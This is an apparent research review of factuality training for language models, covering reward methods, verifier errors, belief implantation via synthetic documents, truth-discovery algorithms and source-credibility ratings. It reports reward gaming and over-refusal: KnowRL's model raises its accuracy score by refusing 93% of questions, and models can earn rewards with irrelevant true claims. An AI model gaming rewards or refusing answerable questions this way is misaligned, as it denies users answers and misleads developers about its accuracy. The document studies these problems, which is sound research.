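| Method | Precision on biographies | Supported claims per biography | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
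| No extra training | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME (preference pairs) | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign (good and bad labels) | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL (reward for short answers) | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| VeriScore reward | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH (reward for short answers) | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

No method substantially improved on the original model. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies were about three words long. The VeriScore reward produced one small but statistically significant gain, on a measure that combines precision and recall and ignores irrelevant claims. The low TruthfulQA score of the model trained with this reward comes almost entirely from the earlier fine-tuning, which changed the format of the model's answers. The fine-tuned model scored 23.6% before training with the reward began.

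KnowRL shows how a method can improve a score while making the model less useful. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An attempt with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. Amatya and colleagues tested the model that KnowRL's developers had released and found that its accuracy, excluding refusals, had risen from 2.0% to 5.7%, a rise similar to the published one. But refusals had risen from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers to 500 questions had fallen from nine to two.

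The comparison is limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a small model, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They also gave the VeriScore reward about a tenth of its published training, which may be too little to show an effect like the one its developers reported, an increase in precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%. Two other results partly held up in the original set-ups. FLAME again made biographies more accurate with a 70-billion-parameter model, but the published claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness did not hold up. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from.

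Nor did the comparison include the all-or-nothing reward or the confidence methods. But Luo and colleagues had trained models with the all-or-nothing and VeriScore rewards to compare with their own method. Their scores, which combine precision with the number of supported claims, were:

| Model | No extra training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Luo and colleagues' marked reasoning |
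|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards barely improved the smaller Qwen models, including the one on which Chen and colleagues had reported large gains. The measure may partly explain this, since a model that drops false claims gets less credit if it also drops some true ones. Both rewards clearly helped Llama, which suggests that longer training might have changed the result for the VeriScore reward in the reproduction. Nobody has yet independently reproduced the larger gains from marked reasoning.

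Scores from different papers don't reliably show which method is best. Liu and Wang report that their model's precision on biographies, 65.9%, is 40% higher than the 47.1% achieved with the VeriScore reward. They took the 47.1% from the original paper, where the same Llama model scored 25.9% before training. The untrained model scored 45.7% in Liu and Wang's own tests and about 35% in Amatya and colleagues' tests. Each method raised precision by about 20 points from its own starting point, so most of the apparent advantage disappears.

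### How often verifiers are wrong

When a verifier's verdicts determine the reward, its mistakes make the reward less accurate. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 verifiers on judging whether a document supports a statement. It scored them by macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements and has a maximum of 100. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, did best at 88.7. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained for the task, scored 81.2. On CoverBench, a set of statements that take several reasoning steps to check, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. Training requires so many checks that Seo and colleagues consider large verifiers impractical for calculating rewards, so developers have reason to choose smaller, weaker ones.

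These are older models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but some statements will still be ambiguous. For example, if the council's accounts show £48.3 million, it isn't clear whether they support "£48 million". Seo and colleagues found that 9% of their 1,749 test items were ambiguous in ways like this and another 7% had the wrong label. They warn against applying those rates to the full benchmarks because they had filtered and sampled the items. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear items and 69% of the ambiguous ones.

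To check VeriScore itself, two of the reproduction study's researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so it often rejects claims that it should accept.

Errors like these change what a reward teaches. Suppose a verifier accepts true claims with probability a and false ones with probability b. Under the reward with a cost per claim, an extra claim now earns pa + (1 − p)b − e on average, so it pays only if

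p > (e − b) / (a − b)

The hand-labelled sample contained equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected. If the researchers' labels are correct, VeriScore accepted about 73% of the true claims in the sample and 4% of the false ones. At those rates, with e set to 0.6, a claim would have to be about 80% likely to be true before including it raised the model's reward. The model would therefore be much more cautious than a developer asking for 60% confidence intended.

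That calculation treats the errors as random. In practice, a verifier will more often reject a true claim when the search finds little about it, so a model can raise its reward by sticking to well-documented subjects. For example, a true claim about a local bypass is more likely to be rejected than one about the Eiffel Tower, even if the model knows both subjects equally well.

### Marking text as false

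A developer could also attach verdicts to a model's training text, as Evans and colleagues propose. The model could then learn from false text without treating it as true, provided it took the verdicts into account.

An experiment by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *Believe It or Not* casts doubt on this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false statement as fact. In some versions, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In others, a longer notice also identified which parts were false.

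Notices that the documents were false weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They made little or no difference to its belief in more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model had registered the notices, since it easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked about them. Even a notice that a document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" didn't weaken its belief in the plausible falsehoods.

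Slocum and colleagues did find one approach that worked, which was to replace the documents with conversations. Each conversation began with an instruction saying that the facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the falsehoods. They suggest that the training changed a role the model could play but not its ordinary answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents worked less well.

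The training objective helps explain why a notice can fail. If d is the notice and x is the false text after it, training increases

log π(x | d)

which is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the text after seeing the notice. Nothing in this objective lowers the probability of the same text without the notice. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, so learning the text in one can make it more likely in the other.

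Scoring the model's own answers affects them directly. If the model writes that the bypass cost £40 million and earns a below-average reward, training lowers the probability of that answer to that question. This doesn't depend on the model learning what a label means and applying it later.

However, the experiment does not fully test marking. Every document about the false statement carried a notice, and no matching set of true documents carried a different label. The tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used did have some effect, and they came in both reliable and unreliable kinds. A developer who marks text would probably need to provide that kind of contrast.

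Scoring answers has a disadvantage too, because it can only choose among answers the model already produces. If none of them contains £48 million, a reward can make £40 million less likely and "I don't know" more likely, but it can't supply the right price. The model could learn the price from the council's accounts instead.

### Truth or the verifier's approval

The best evidence that claim checks teach something about truth comes from the short questions that Chen and colleagues used, whose answers they graded against known correct ones rather than web search results. The model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, even though no verifier was available to flag errors. It must have relied on some internal signal correlated with being right, which training had taught it to act on.

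Long answers provide weaker evidence, because researchers usually grade them with the same kind of verifier that produced the reward. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and the methods' ranking changed. They also scored all the methods' answers with each method's reward. FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the original model's answers than to FLAME's own. The rewards did not largely agree, as they should have if they all measured truth.

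A model can also earn these rewards without becoming more accurate, for instance by adding true but irrelevant statements.

The verdicts also depend on where the evidence comes from. In describing their reward, Chen and colleagues assume a collection of reliable documents, but for each question they used up to ten web pages from a Google search, and they mention no check on who had published them. The search engine's ranking therefore determines which sources the verifier relies on. If the *Harbour Gazette*'s report and the blogs that copied it fill the first page of results, the verifier will accept the £40 million figure, and training will make the model more likely to repeat it.

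## The case for estimating source reliability and claim truth together

The third position, truth discovery, is to estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. A program doesn't have to decide how reliable the *Harbour Gazette* is before it works out what the bypass cost, or the other way round.

The program needs no ratings to start with, so it can score obscure sites that no rater has reviewed. It scores every outlet only on its claims, regardless of the outlet's age or fame, and it gives each claim a probability of being true instead of labeling it true or false.

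### How the two estimates feed each other

TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008, was an early program of this kind. It and many of its successors follow roughly the same loop:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Use the accuracies to calculate how likely each competing claim is to be true.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the claims it made.
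4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the *Gazette* and two other imaginary papers, the *Herald* and the *Echo*, each answer the same five yes-or-no questions. The *Gazette* agrees with the *Herald* alone on two questions and with the *Echo* alone on two others. On the fifth, both rivals contradict it. If the papers make their mistakes independently, the loop gives these results:

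| Pass | Chance that the *Gazette* is right on question five | *Gazette*'s accuracy | Each rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% | 56% |
| 2 | 57% | 66% | 49% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| Final | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The first pass rejects the *Gazette*'s answer to question five, as a simple vote would. But the *Gazette* has been in the majority four times and each of its two rivals only three times, so it has the best record after that pass. On the second pass, its record outweighs those of both rivals combined.

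Five questions are too few to justify a final accuracy estimate of 100%. The loop feeds its own estimates back in as evidence, so a small lead keeps growing. TruthFinder also overestimated accuracy on real data. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava ran a simplified version of it on online bookstores' author lists for computer-science books. It estimated the stores' average accuracy at 91%, but a comparison with the books' covers gave 54%.

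### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google estimated source reliability and claim truth together in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion web pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

Agreement on a fact like this is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, because there are more ways to be wrong. For a question with four options, a source's support multiplied the odds of an answer by 3r / (1 − r). With n wrong values and a source that is right with probability A, the factor is

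nA / (1 − A)

When A is 60%, this is 1.5 for a yes-or-no question and 15 for a question with ten possible wrong answers. In Dong and colleagues' example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. By the formula, "USA" is 99.5% likely to be right.

The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In the same example, five programs of varying quality reported "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, and some of the reports came from pages that didn't give a nationality. Dong and colleagues added another layer to the loop so that a site wouldn't lose trust when Google misread it. This layer estimates how reliable each extraction program is and whether a page really contains the fact.

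Dong and colleagues obtained trust scores for 5.6 million websites and compared the scores of 2,000 of them with PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's popularity. The two measures were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. They also examined 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

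This is good evidence that links don't measure accuracy, but weaker evidence that the trust scores do, because the researchers had no independent measure of each site's accuracy and hand-checked a random sample of only high-scoring sites. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, can get a high score by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. The three-part format also leaves out much of what a newspaper prints, such as an explanation of why a bypass ran over budget.

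### Why copying matters

Suppose an auditor who is right 95% of the time says that the bypass went over budget, and several independent blogs that are each right 60% of the time say that it didn't. If the odds were even beforehand, the auditor's claim multiplies the odds that the bypass went over budget by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each blog's claim divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| Who says no | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
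|---|---|---|
| Two independent blogs | 19 / 1.5² = 8.4 | 0.89 |
| Eight independent blogs | 19 / 1.5⁸ = 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Eight blogs that copied one another | 19 / 1.5 = 12.7 | 0.93 |

Eight unreliable blogs can together outweigh one reliable auditor, but not if seven of the blogs copied the eighth. A program that doesn't detect the copying puts the probability that the auditor is right at 0.43 instead of 0.93. On its next pass, it raises its estimate of the blogs' accuracy and lowers its estimate of the auditor's, which makes the same mistake more likely on other questions.

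To find copiers, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava look for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but two sources that make the same unusual mistake probably got it from the same place. For the bookstores, they assumed that each shop was wrong 20% of the time, that each book had 100 possible wrong author lists, and that copiers copied 80% of their entries. With those settings, their formulas change the odds that one of two shops depends on the other as follows:

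| What the two shops list for a book | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same correct authors | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong authors | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different authors | Divided by 5 |

Finding shared mistakes requires an estimate of which answers are wrong, so the program estimates copying in the same loop as accuracy and truth. The figure of 400 also depends on wrong answers being spread evenly. Some mistakes are common, and two sites that both say a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck may not have copied each other. One version of the program therefore gives less weight to common mistakes as evidence of copying.

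The data covered 877 bookstores. On 100 books whose covers showed the right authors, the methods got these shares right:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Detecting copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar answers | 89% |

Copy detection helped more than accuracy weighting. The most copied shops were not especially good sources, since a vote among the ten most copied was right only 58% of the time.

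Joint estimation can do worse than a simple vote when it ignores copying between sources. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared methods on data that 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-tracking sites published in 2011.

| Method | Stock data correct | Flight data correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Simple vote after removing known copiers | 92.3% | 92.7% |
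| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| TruthFinder, given each site's measured accuracy | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| Joint estimation with copy detection | 89.2% | 94.3% |

Several of the flight sites copied data from one another, including a group of four that was right only 53% of the time. TruthFinder counted their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gave lower ratings to sites that had the right times. Copy detection solved this problem on the flight data but made the results worse on the stock data, where it counted figures very close to the truth as shared mistakes and falsely detected copying. The measured accuracies came from the same items that Li and colleagues used to score the methods, so the fourth row somewhat overstates performance.

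Google's trust scores did not account for sources copying from one another. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet scaled copy detection to billions of web sources.

### Refining labels that come from outlets

A developer who already has source ratings can use them as a first guess and then look for claims that don't fit. In *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022) did this with about 14,600 Twitter threads on Covid-19 vaccines. Each thread began with a post that referred to a rated news site, and they labelled the thread reliable or unreliable according to the site's rating. When they compared these labels with human labels on 256 threads, 17% were wrong, partly because people sometimes link to an article to dispute it.

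To find the errors in the weak labels, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on those labels and noted where its predictions differed from them. They also grouped users who often retweeted one another and recorded whether each group mostly shared reliable or unreliable sites. If the classifier and the user's group both contradicted a label, the program reversed it. If they contradicted each other, or the classifier's confidence was low, the program sent the thread to a person or discarded it.

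The procedure flagged 84% of the wrong labels, but about 60% of the labels it flagged were correct. A classifier trained on the refined labels had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.818, compared with 0.774 for one trained on the original labels.

The gain is modest, and the method is weakest where a developer most needs it. Both signals depend on the outlet ratings, because the classifier learned from them and the groups got their labels from the sites their members shared. If a regular reader of good newspapers posts the *Gazette*'s wrong figure of £40 million, both signals will probably support the "reliable" label. The test may also miss such errors, since Sharma and colleagues used ratings to decide that reports from the Associated Press and NPR, two American news organisations, were true.

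### Building an outlet's score from its pages

The reverse approach is to judge an outlet's articles and use those judgments to score the outlet. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, searched Google for evidence and labeled each article as factual, mixed or misleading. It also checked for bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. The model was not given the site's name.

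Outlets change, so recent articles count for more. If a site's newest article is from year y and another is from year x, the older one gets a weight of

1 / (y − x + 1)

An article from last year counts half as much as one from this year, and one from nine years ago counts a tenth as much. With these weights, the program matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of low, medium or high credibility for 88% of sites, up from 83% without them. It scored 92% on 60 sites whose articles the model was unlikely to have seen in training.

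The result shows that a program can reproduce one organisation's ratings, including any errors in them, from articles alone. The program also needs enough articles from each site. It rated Fox News as highly credible, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low, because the data contained only one Fox article, which was accurate and neutral. Eldifrawi and colleagues found no errors for sites with at least eight articles.

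Science Feedback, a nonprofit that checks scientific claims, combines ratings of sources with ratings of claims in its *Consensus Credibility Scores* for about 24,000 domains. The scores are averages of many organisations' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these organisations rate whole domains, but some rate single pages, and Science Feedback converts the page ratings into a domain score. In the data from its own fact-checking portal, a false page adds 2 penalty points, a page that lacks context adds 0.2, and a true page subtracts 2. Science Feedback divides each domain's total by the site's monthly visitors in millions, and leaves out domains with fewer than five rated pages.

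Science Feedback divides a site's points by its monthly visitors because fact-checkers look harder at popular sites. The BBC appears more than 100 times in the database, partly because it publishes so much. But the correction is crude. Suppose two sites each have ten false pages and no others on record, for 20 points each. If one has 500 million monthly visitors, it scores 0.04 points per million, which Science Feedback converts into a perfect 1. If the other has 10 million, it scores 2 points per million, which becomes 0.

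The average also counts some ratings twice. It includes Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media separately, as well as the merged scores of Lin and colleagues, which already incorporate both. Science Feedback gives all raters equal weight and suggests that future versions could give less to those who are usually far from the consensus. That would apply truth discovery to the raters, and unless it accounted for copying, it would give more weight to raters who borrowed from one another.

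### Ratings by outlet and topic

In Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, editors summarise past arguments about whether outlets are fit to cite, and they can rate one outlet differently for different subjects. Science Feedback uses this list but loses those differences by converting the entries into one number per web domain. The number starts at 0.875 for a reliable source, 0.5 where editors reached no consensus and 0.125 for an unreliable source.

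Joint estimation can automatically give a source separate ratings for different kinds of claims. Google's program could give a site one accuracy for dates of birth and another for nationalities. Li and colleagues tested separate accuracies for each type of data, such as a share's closing price or its dividend. On the stock data, this raised one method from 91.3% correct to 92.9%. On the flight data, the same method fell from 84.4% to 83.3% on the day they examined most closely, but its average over a month rose from 86.6% to 95.6%.

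Finer ratings each rest on less evidence. If checkers have judged 60 of the *Gazette*'s claims, dividing them evenly among six subjects leaves ten per subject. An outlet that is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, so it could easily look excellent on a subject by luck. Google's program dealt with this by merging categories from the same site when one had fewer than five facts.

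### Joint estimation with language models

Developers can use the loop on the documents a model retrieves before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) proposes a system that writes test questions from the documents, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and collects an answer from each source. The system starts by weighting all sources equally, takes a weighted vote on every question, re-estimates each source's reliability from the results, and repeats. When a user asks something new, it weights each source's answer by that source's estimated reliability. No person has to rate a source or check a claim, but the method, like filtering search results, doesn't teach the model anything.

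A developer could also use the estimates in training. The source scores could filter or weight training text, and the claim probabilities could replace a verifier's yes-or-no verdicts in a reward. Suppose the model states that the bypass went over budget, under the reward that subtracts 0.6 per claim. If the program accounts for the eight blogs having copied one another, the claim earns 0.93 − 0.6 = 0.33. If the program treats the blogs as independent, the claim earns 0.43 − 0.6 = −0.17, and training makes the model less likely to give the answer that is probably right.

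### Shared errors, short records and starting values

Truth discovery can't recover a fact that hardly any source reports. Li and colleagues examined 20 mistakes that their best method made on the flight data. In seven of them, more than half the sites gave the wrong value, and only the airline's own site and at most three others gave the right one. This is a serious weakness for training a truthful model, because popular myths are such errors. Copy detection may not help, since people can repeat a myth without copying from any one site.

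Many sources also make too few claims for anyone to judge their reliability. Google's extraction programs found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages, and fewer than five on 74% of the pages where they found any. Checked claims are even scarcer, which makes it hard to tell which truth-discovery method works best. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve of these methods and reports that testing them on a small set of known answers biases the comparison.

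The starting values can decide the outcome. In the example of the three newspapers, the loop started with each paper's accuracy set at 80%. If it starts at 40%, it settles on the opposite answer to all five questions, with the *Gazette* always wrong and the other two right 60% of the time. Both solutions fit the papers' answers equally well. The only reason to prefer the first is the assumption that sources are usually right, which is reasonable for dates of birth but less so for a subject that hoax sites dominate.

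Outside information about how accurate each source is can improve the estimates. When Dong and colleagues at Google set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a large public database of facts, instead of assuming 80% for every source, the average squared error of the program's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They also took many of the correct answers for this test from Freebase, so the true gain may be smaller. Li and colleagues suggest starting instead by checking a sample of each source's claims or by using the items on which most sources already agree. Using agreement requires no extra data, but it brings back the risk of trusting sites that copied one another.

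## How well source ratings predict whether claims are true

An outlet's rating is useful as a starting value, or as a training label, only so far as it tracks the truth of what the outlet publishes. Suppose outlet A publishes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and outlet B publishes 1,000, of which 600 are true. A rater who puts A above B has ranked them perfectly. If a developer then labels everything from A true and everything from B false, the result is:

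| | Actually true | Actually false |
|---|---|---|
| From A, labelled true | 950 | 50 |
| From B, labelled false | 600 | 400 |

The labels are wrong for 650 of the 2,000 claims, and 600 of those errors are true claims from B. Labelling all 2,000 claims true would have produced only 450 errors. The correlation between label and truth is

(950 × 400 − 50 × 600) / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 1,550 × 450) ≈ 0.42

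where 1,550 and 450 are the total numbers of true and false claims.

This is why the strong agreement between rating organisations says little about labels for claims. Agreement concerns how outlets compare with one another. Every rater in the world could agree about A and B, and be right, and the developer would still have 650 wrong labels, because those errors come from variation within each outlet. More generally, a score that gives each outlet's exact accuracy correlates with the truth of single claims at

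s / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of all claims that are true and s is the standard deviation of the outlets' accuracies. In the example, p is 0.775 and s is 0.175. The correlation gets close to 1 only if some outlets are nearly always right and the others nearly always wrong, and few outlets are wrong that often, since even a hoax site gets most names and dates right. Errors in the ratings lower the figure further. With the same spread of accuracies across many outlets, a score that correlates at 0.8 with their real accuracy would correlate with the truth of their claims at only 0.8 × 0.42, or about 0.34.

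### What a graded score repairs

A developer doesn't have to turn scores into verdicts. Each claim from A could get a 95% chance of being true and each claim from B a 60% chance. One way to compare the options is the average squared difference between the label and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

| Label | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| True for A, false for B | 0.325 |
| 77.5% for every claim, whoever made it | 0.174 |
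| 95% for A, 60% for B | 0.144 |

The graded score is the best of the three, mainly because B's 600 true claims no longer count as false. But it is only 18% better than ignoring the source, and its correlation with the truth is still 0.42. All of B's claims get 60%, so the score doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones.

A source rating can be used as the chance that a claim is true only if it is a probability. A NewsGuard score of 60 means that a site has earned 60 points for its practices, not that 60% of its claims are true. To convert the scores into probabilities, somebody would have to check a sample of claims from sites at each score.

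A source rating that is a poor guide to individual claims can still work well for resolving contradictions between sources and filtering text. If A and B contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, both answers were equally likely beforehand and the sources' errors are independent, the odds that A is right are 19 to 1.5, a probability of about 93%. Deleting B's text cuts the share of false claims from 22.5% to 5%, but also removes 600 true ones. Weighting the text by exp(R/β), with β at 0.5, keeps all of it and cuts the false share to about 17%.

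### A thousand political articles

A and B are invented, and real outlets could be easier or harder to tell apart. In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (2023), Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues compared source labels with verdicts on individual articles. They began with about 102,000 articles that had a credibility label from NewsGuard and a left or right label from BuzzFeed, both based only on the outlet. They kept stories about American politics from the first ten days of February 2018 and drew 250 from each of four groups of outlets: high-rated left, low-rated left, high-rated right and low-rated right.

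Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former professional fact-checker, divided the 1,000 articles between them. They checked the claims in each against published fact-checks, primary sources such as videos of speeches, and coverage in reputable newspapers. They dropped 93 articles that weren't about American politics, 104 that were politically neutral, and 97 that were unverifiable, many of them pure opinion. They coded the remaining 706 as mostly true (516), a mix of true and false (169), or mostly false (21). Park and colleagues then combined the mixed and mostly false articles and labeled them all false.

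| NewsGuard's label for the outlet | Articles coded mixed or false | Articles coded mostly true | Share mixed or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credibility | 118 | 250 | 32% |
| High credibility | 72 | 222 | 24% |

The source label matched the verdict for 340 of 662 articles (51%). In Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*, Lauren Feldman, one of the researchers, says that labelling articles by source is as bad as flipping a coin. Labelling every article true would have done better, matching 71% of the verdicts. The correlation between label and verdict was about 0.08.

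The table leaves out 44 articles from CNN and NPR, because BuzzFeed put both in the centre. The coders found all 44 mostly true. Including them raises the match to 54% and the correlation to 0.12, still far below the 0.42 for the invented outlets.

Part of the explanation is the same as for B. Most articles from the low-rated outlets were mostly true, so labeling them all "false" got most of them wrong. But the ratings also did a poor job of separating these particular outlets, as the figures for outlets with more than 30 articles show.

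| Outlet | NewsGuard's label | Articles | Share mixed or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer Report | Low | 63 | 75% |
| News Busters | High | 79 | 41% |
| CNS News | High | 31 | 32% |
| Infowars | Low | 43 | 30% |
| National Review | High | 37 | 24% |
| Breitbart | Low | 80 | 23% |
| Politicus USA | High | 47 | 17% |
| Bipartisan Report | Low | 76 | 16% |
| Shareblue | Low | 62 | 11% |
| Salon | High | 76 | 5% |
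| CNN | High | 39 | 0% |

The gap between the two groups depends on a single site, Palmer Report. Without it, the low-rated outlets' share drops to 23%, slightly below the high-rated outlets' 24%.

The outlets' rates ranged from 0% to 75%. Scoring each outlet by its own rate would have given a correlation of 0.49 with the verdicts across all 706 articles, though that figure is slightly inflated because the rates come from the same articles. Much of the poor result therefore comes from NewsGuard's binary labels for these 18 outlets, and better ratings could have done several times as well. Even the best possible true-or-false label for each outlet, which is "false" for Palmer Report, FrontPage Magazine and the Daily Signal and "true" for the rest, matches only 80% of the verdicts.

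The ratings also predicted accuracy better for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones. Among left-leaning outlets, the coders found 12% of articles from high-rated sites mixed or false and 32% from low-rated ones. Among right-leaning outlets, the figures were 36% and 32%, so the high-rated sites did slightly worse. This provides a little of the evidence missing from the dispute over NewsGuard's political bias, and it doesn't suggest that NewsGuard was too harsh on the conservative sites it rated highly. But there were only five high-rated right-leaning outlets, News Busters supplied 32 of their 56 mixed or false articles, and the verdicts depend on two people's judgement.

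### How much of the result comes from the design

The sample contained little ordinary news. Every outlet needed a left or right label to enter the four groups, so apart from CNN and NPR, the high-rated group consisted of partisan sites such as News Busters, Salon and *National Review*. Reuters and the Associated Press were missing. Leaving out neutral articles also removed much of the plain reporting, where a careful outlet probably has its biggest advantage. Both choices reduce the spread of accuracies, s, and therefore the highest correlation any source rating could reach.

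Counting "mixed" articles as false matters even more, because they make up 169 of the 190. An article was mixed if its headline or one major claim was exaggerated, speculative, out of context or otherwise misleading, even if everything else in it was true. Suppose each article makes ten important claims and errors fall independently. Then 32% of articles contain at least one error when 3.8% of claims are false, and 24% do when 2.8% are. On those assumptions, a developer who labelled every claim from the low-rated outlets false would be wrong 96% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figures will differ, but the share of false articles usually overstates the share of false claims when one bad claim is enough to count an article as false.

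Mistakes by the coders explain little of why the correlation is only 0.08. On a trial set of 110 articles, the coders' agreement about credibility was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting for that much disagreement would raise the correlation to about 0.10. Park and colleagues describe hiding the outlet's name only when the coders judged political leaning. If the coders could see the name while judging credibility, the outlet's reputation may have moved their verdicts closer to the source label, and the true correlation would then be even lower.

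The articles also cover one subject over ten days, and political sites may treat other subjects differently. The study is good evidence that NewsGuard's two-way label barely predicts whether the claims in an article from a partisan American site are true, but it can't show how well the label predicts this across the web as a whole.

### Samples that fact-checkers chose

*The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection* (Torabi Asr and Taboada, 2018) had already raised the problem, using articles collected from fact-checking websites. According to Park and colleagues, it compared the source's reputation with verdicts on the content of 312 articles that Snopes had examined, and found only a limited match.

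Because fact-checkers pick doubtful stories, that sample is biased against source ratings. It leaves out a good newspaper's hundreds of routine, accurate reports but includes its rare dubious one. Suppose outlets A and B each make 1,000 claims, of which 50 of A's and 400 of B's are false, and fact-checkers examine every false claim but only one true claim in twenty. The sample then has about 48 true claims from A and 30 from B, so A's accuracy appears to be 49% instead of 95%, and B's 7% instead of 60%. A developer couldn't use either figure to judge how reliable the outlet's ordinary output is.

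### Why tweets matched better

Sharma and colleagues found a much closer match between source ratings and the truth of claims in tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. The source labels were wrong for 17% of the tweets in their test set, and for 15% of another 150 tweets from the whole collection that they labelled by hand.

The choice of outlets probably explains much of the difference from Park and colleagues' 49%. Sharma and colleagues used 124 sites with a record of highly factual reporting and 1,380 that raters had listed as unreliable or conspiratorial, and left out sites in between. Some of the unreliable sites came from a NewsGuard list of publishers that had spread false information about Covid-19. The ratings were therefore partly based on the outlets' record on the subject of the tweets, unlike a general score for a political site.

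### Fresh articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets

The most useful sample for this question would draw stories from the full range of outlets without selecting them for being doubtful. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) used a sample close to this to test whether groups of laypeople could replace professional fact-checkers. Laypeople and fact-checkers both judged 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, and the laypeople did worse.

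Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) took the stories for *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* from five streams: liberal mainstream sites, conservative mainstream sites, and low-quality sites that were liberal, conservative or of no clear leaning. Each day, they took the most popular article in each stream. Picking by popularity kept their own judgement out of the selection, and using fresh articles meant that the fact-checkers had no published verdict to copy.

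The same team used the method again in two experiments on how readers judge news. Aslett, Godel and colleagues, in *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, list 100 articles from 20 days between November 2019 and January 2020, with the most common verdict among the professional fact-checkers on each. Sorting them by type of outlet gives:

| Type of outlet | Articles | True | False or misleading | No clear verdict |
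|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 40 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-quality, conservative | 20 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Low-quality, liberal | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Low-quality, no clear leaning | 20 | 13 | 5 | 2 |

Fact-checkers judged 33% of the articles from low-quality sites false or misleading, and 2.5% of those from mainstream sites. The only such mainstream article came from a conservative site and played down climate change as a cause of Australia's bushfires by pointing to arrests for arson.

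These figures are very close to those for the invented outlets. Excluding the nine articles without a clear verdict, labelling the mainstream articles true and the rest false gives the right label for 64%. Labelling every article true would be right for 77%. The correlation between label and verdict is again 0.42.

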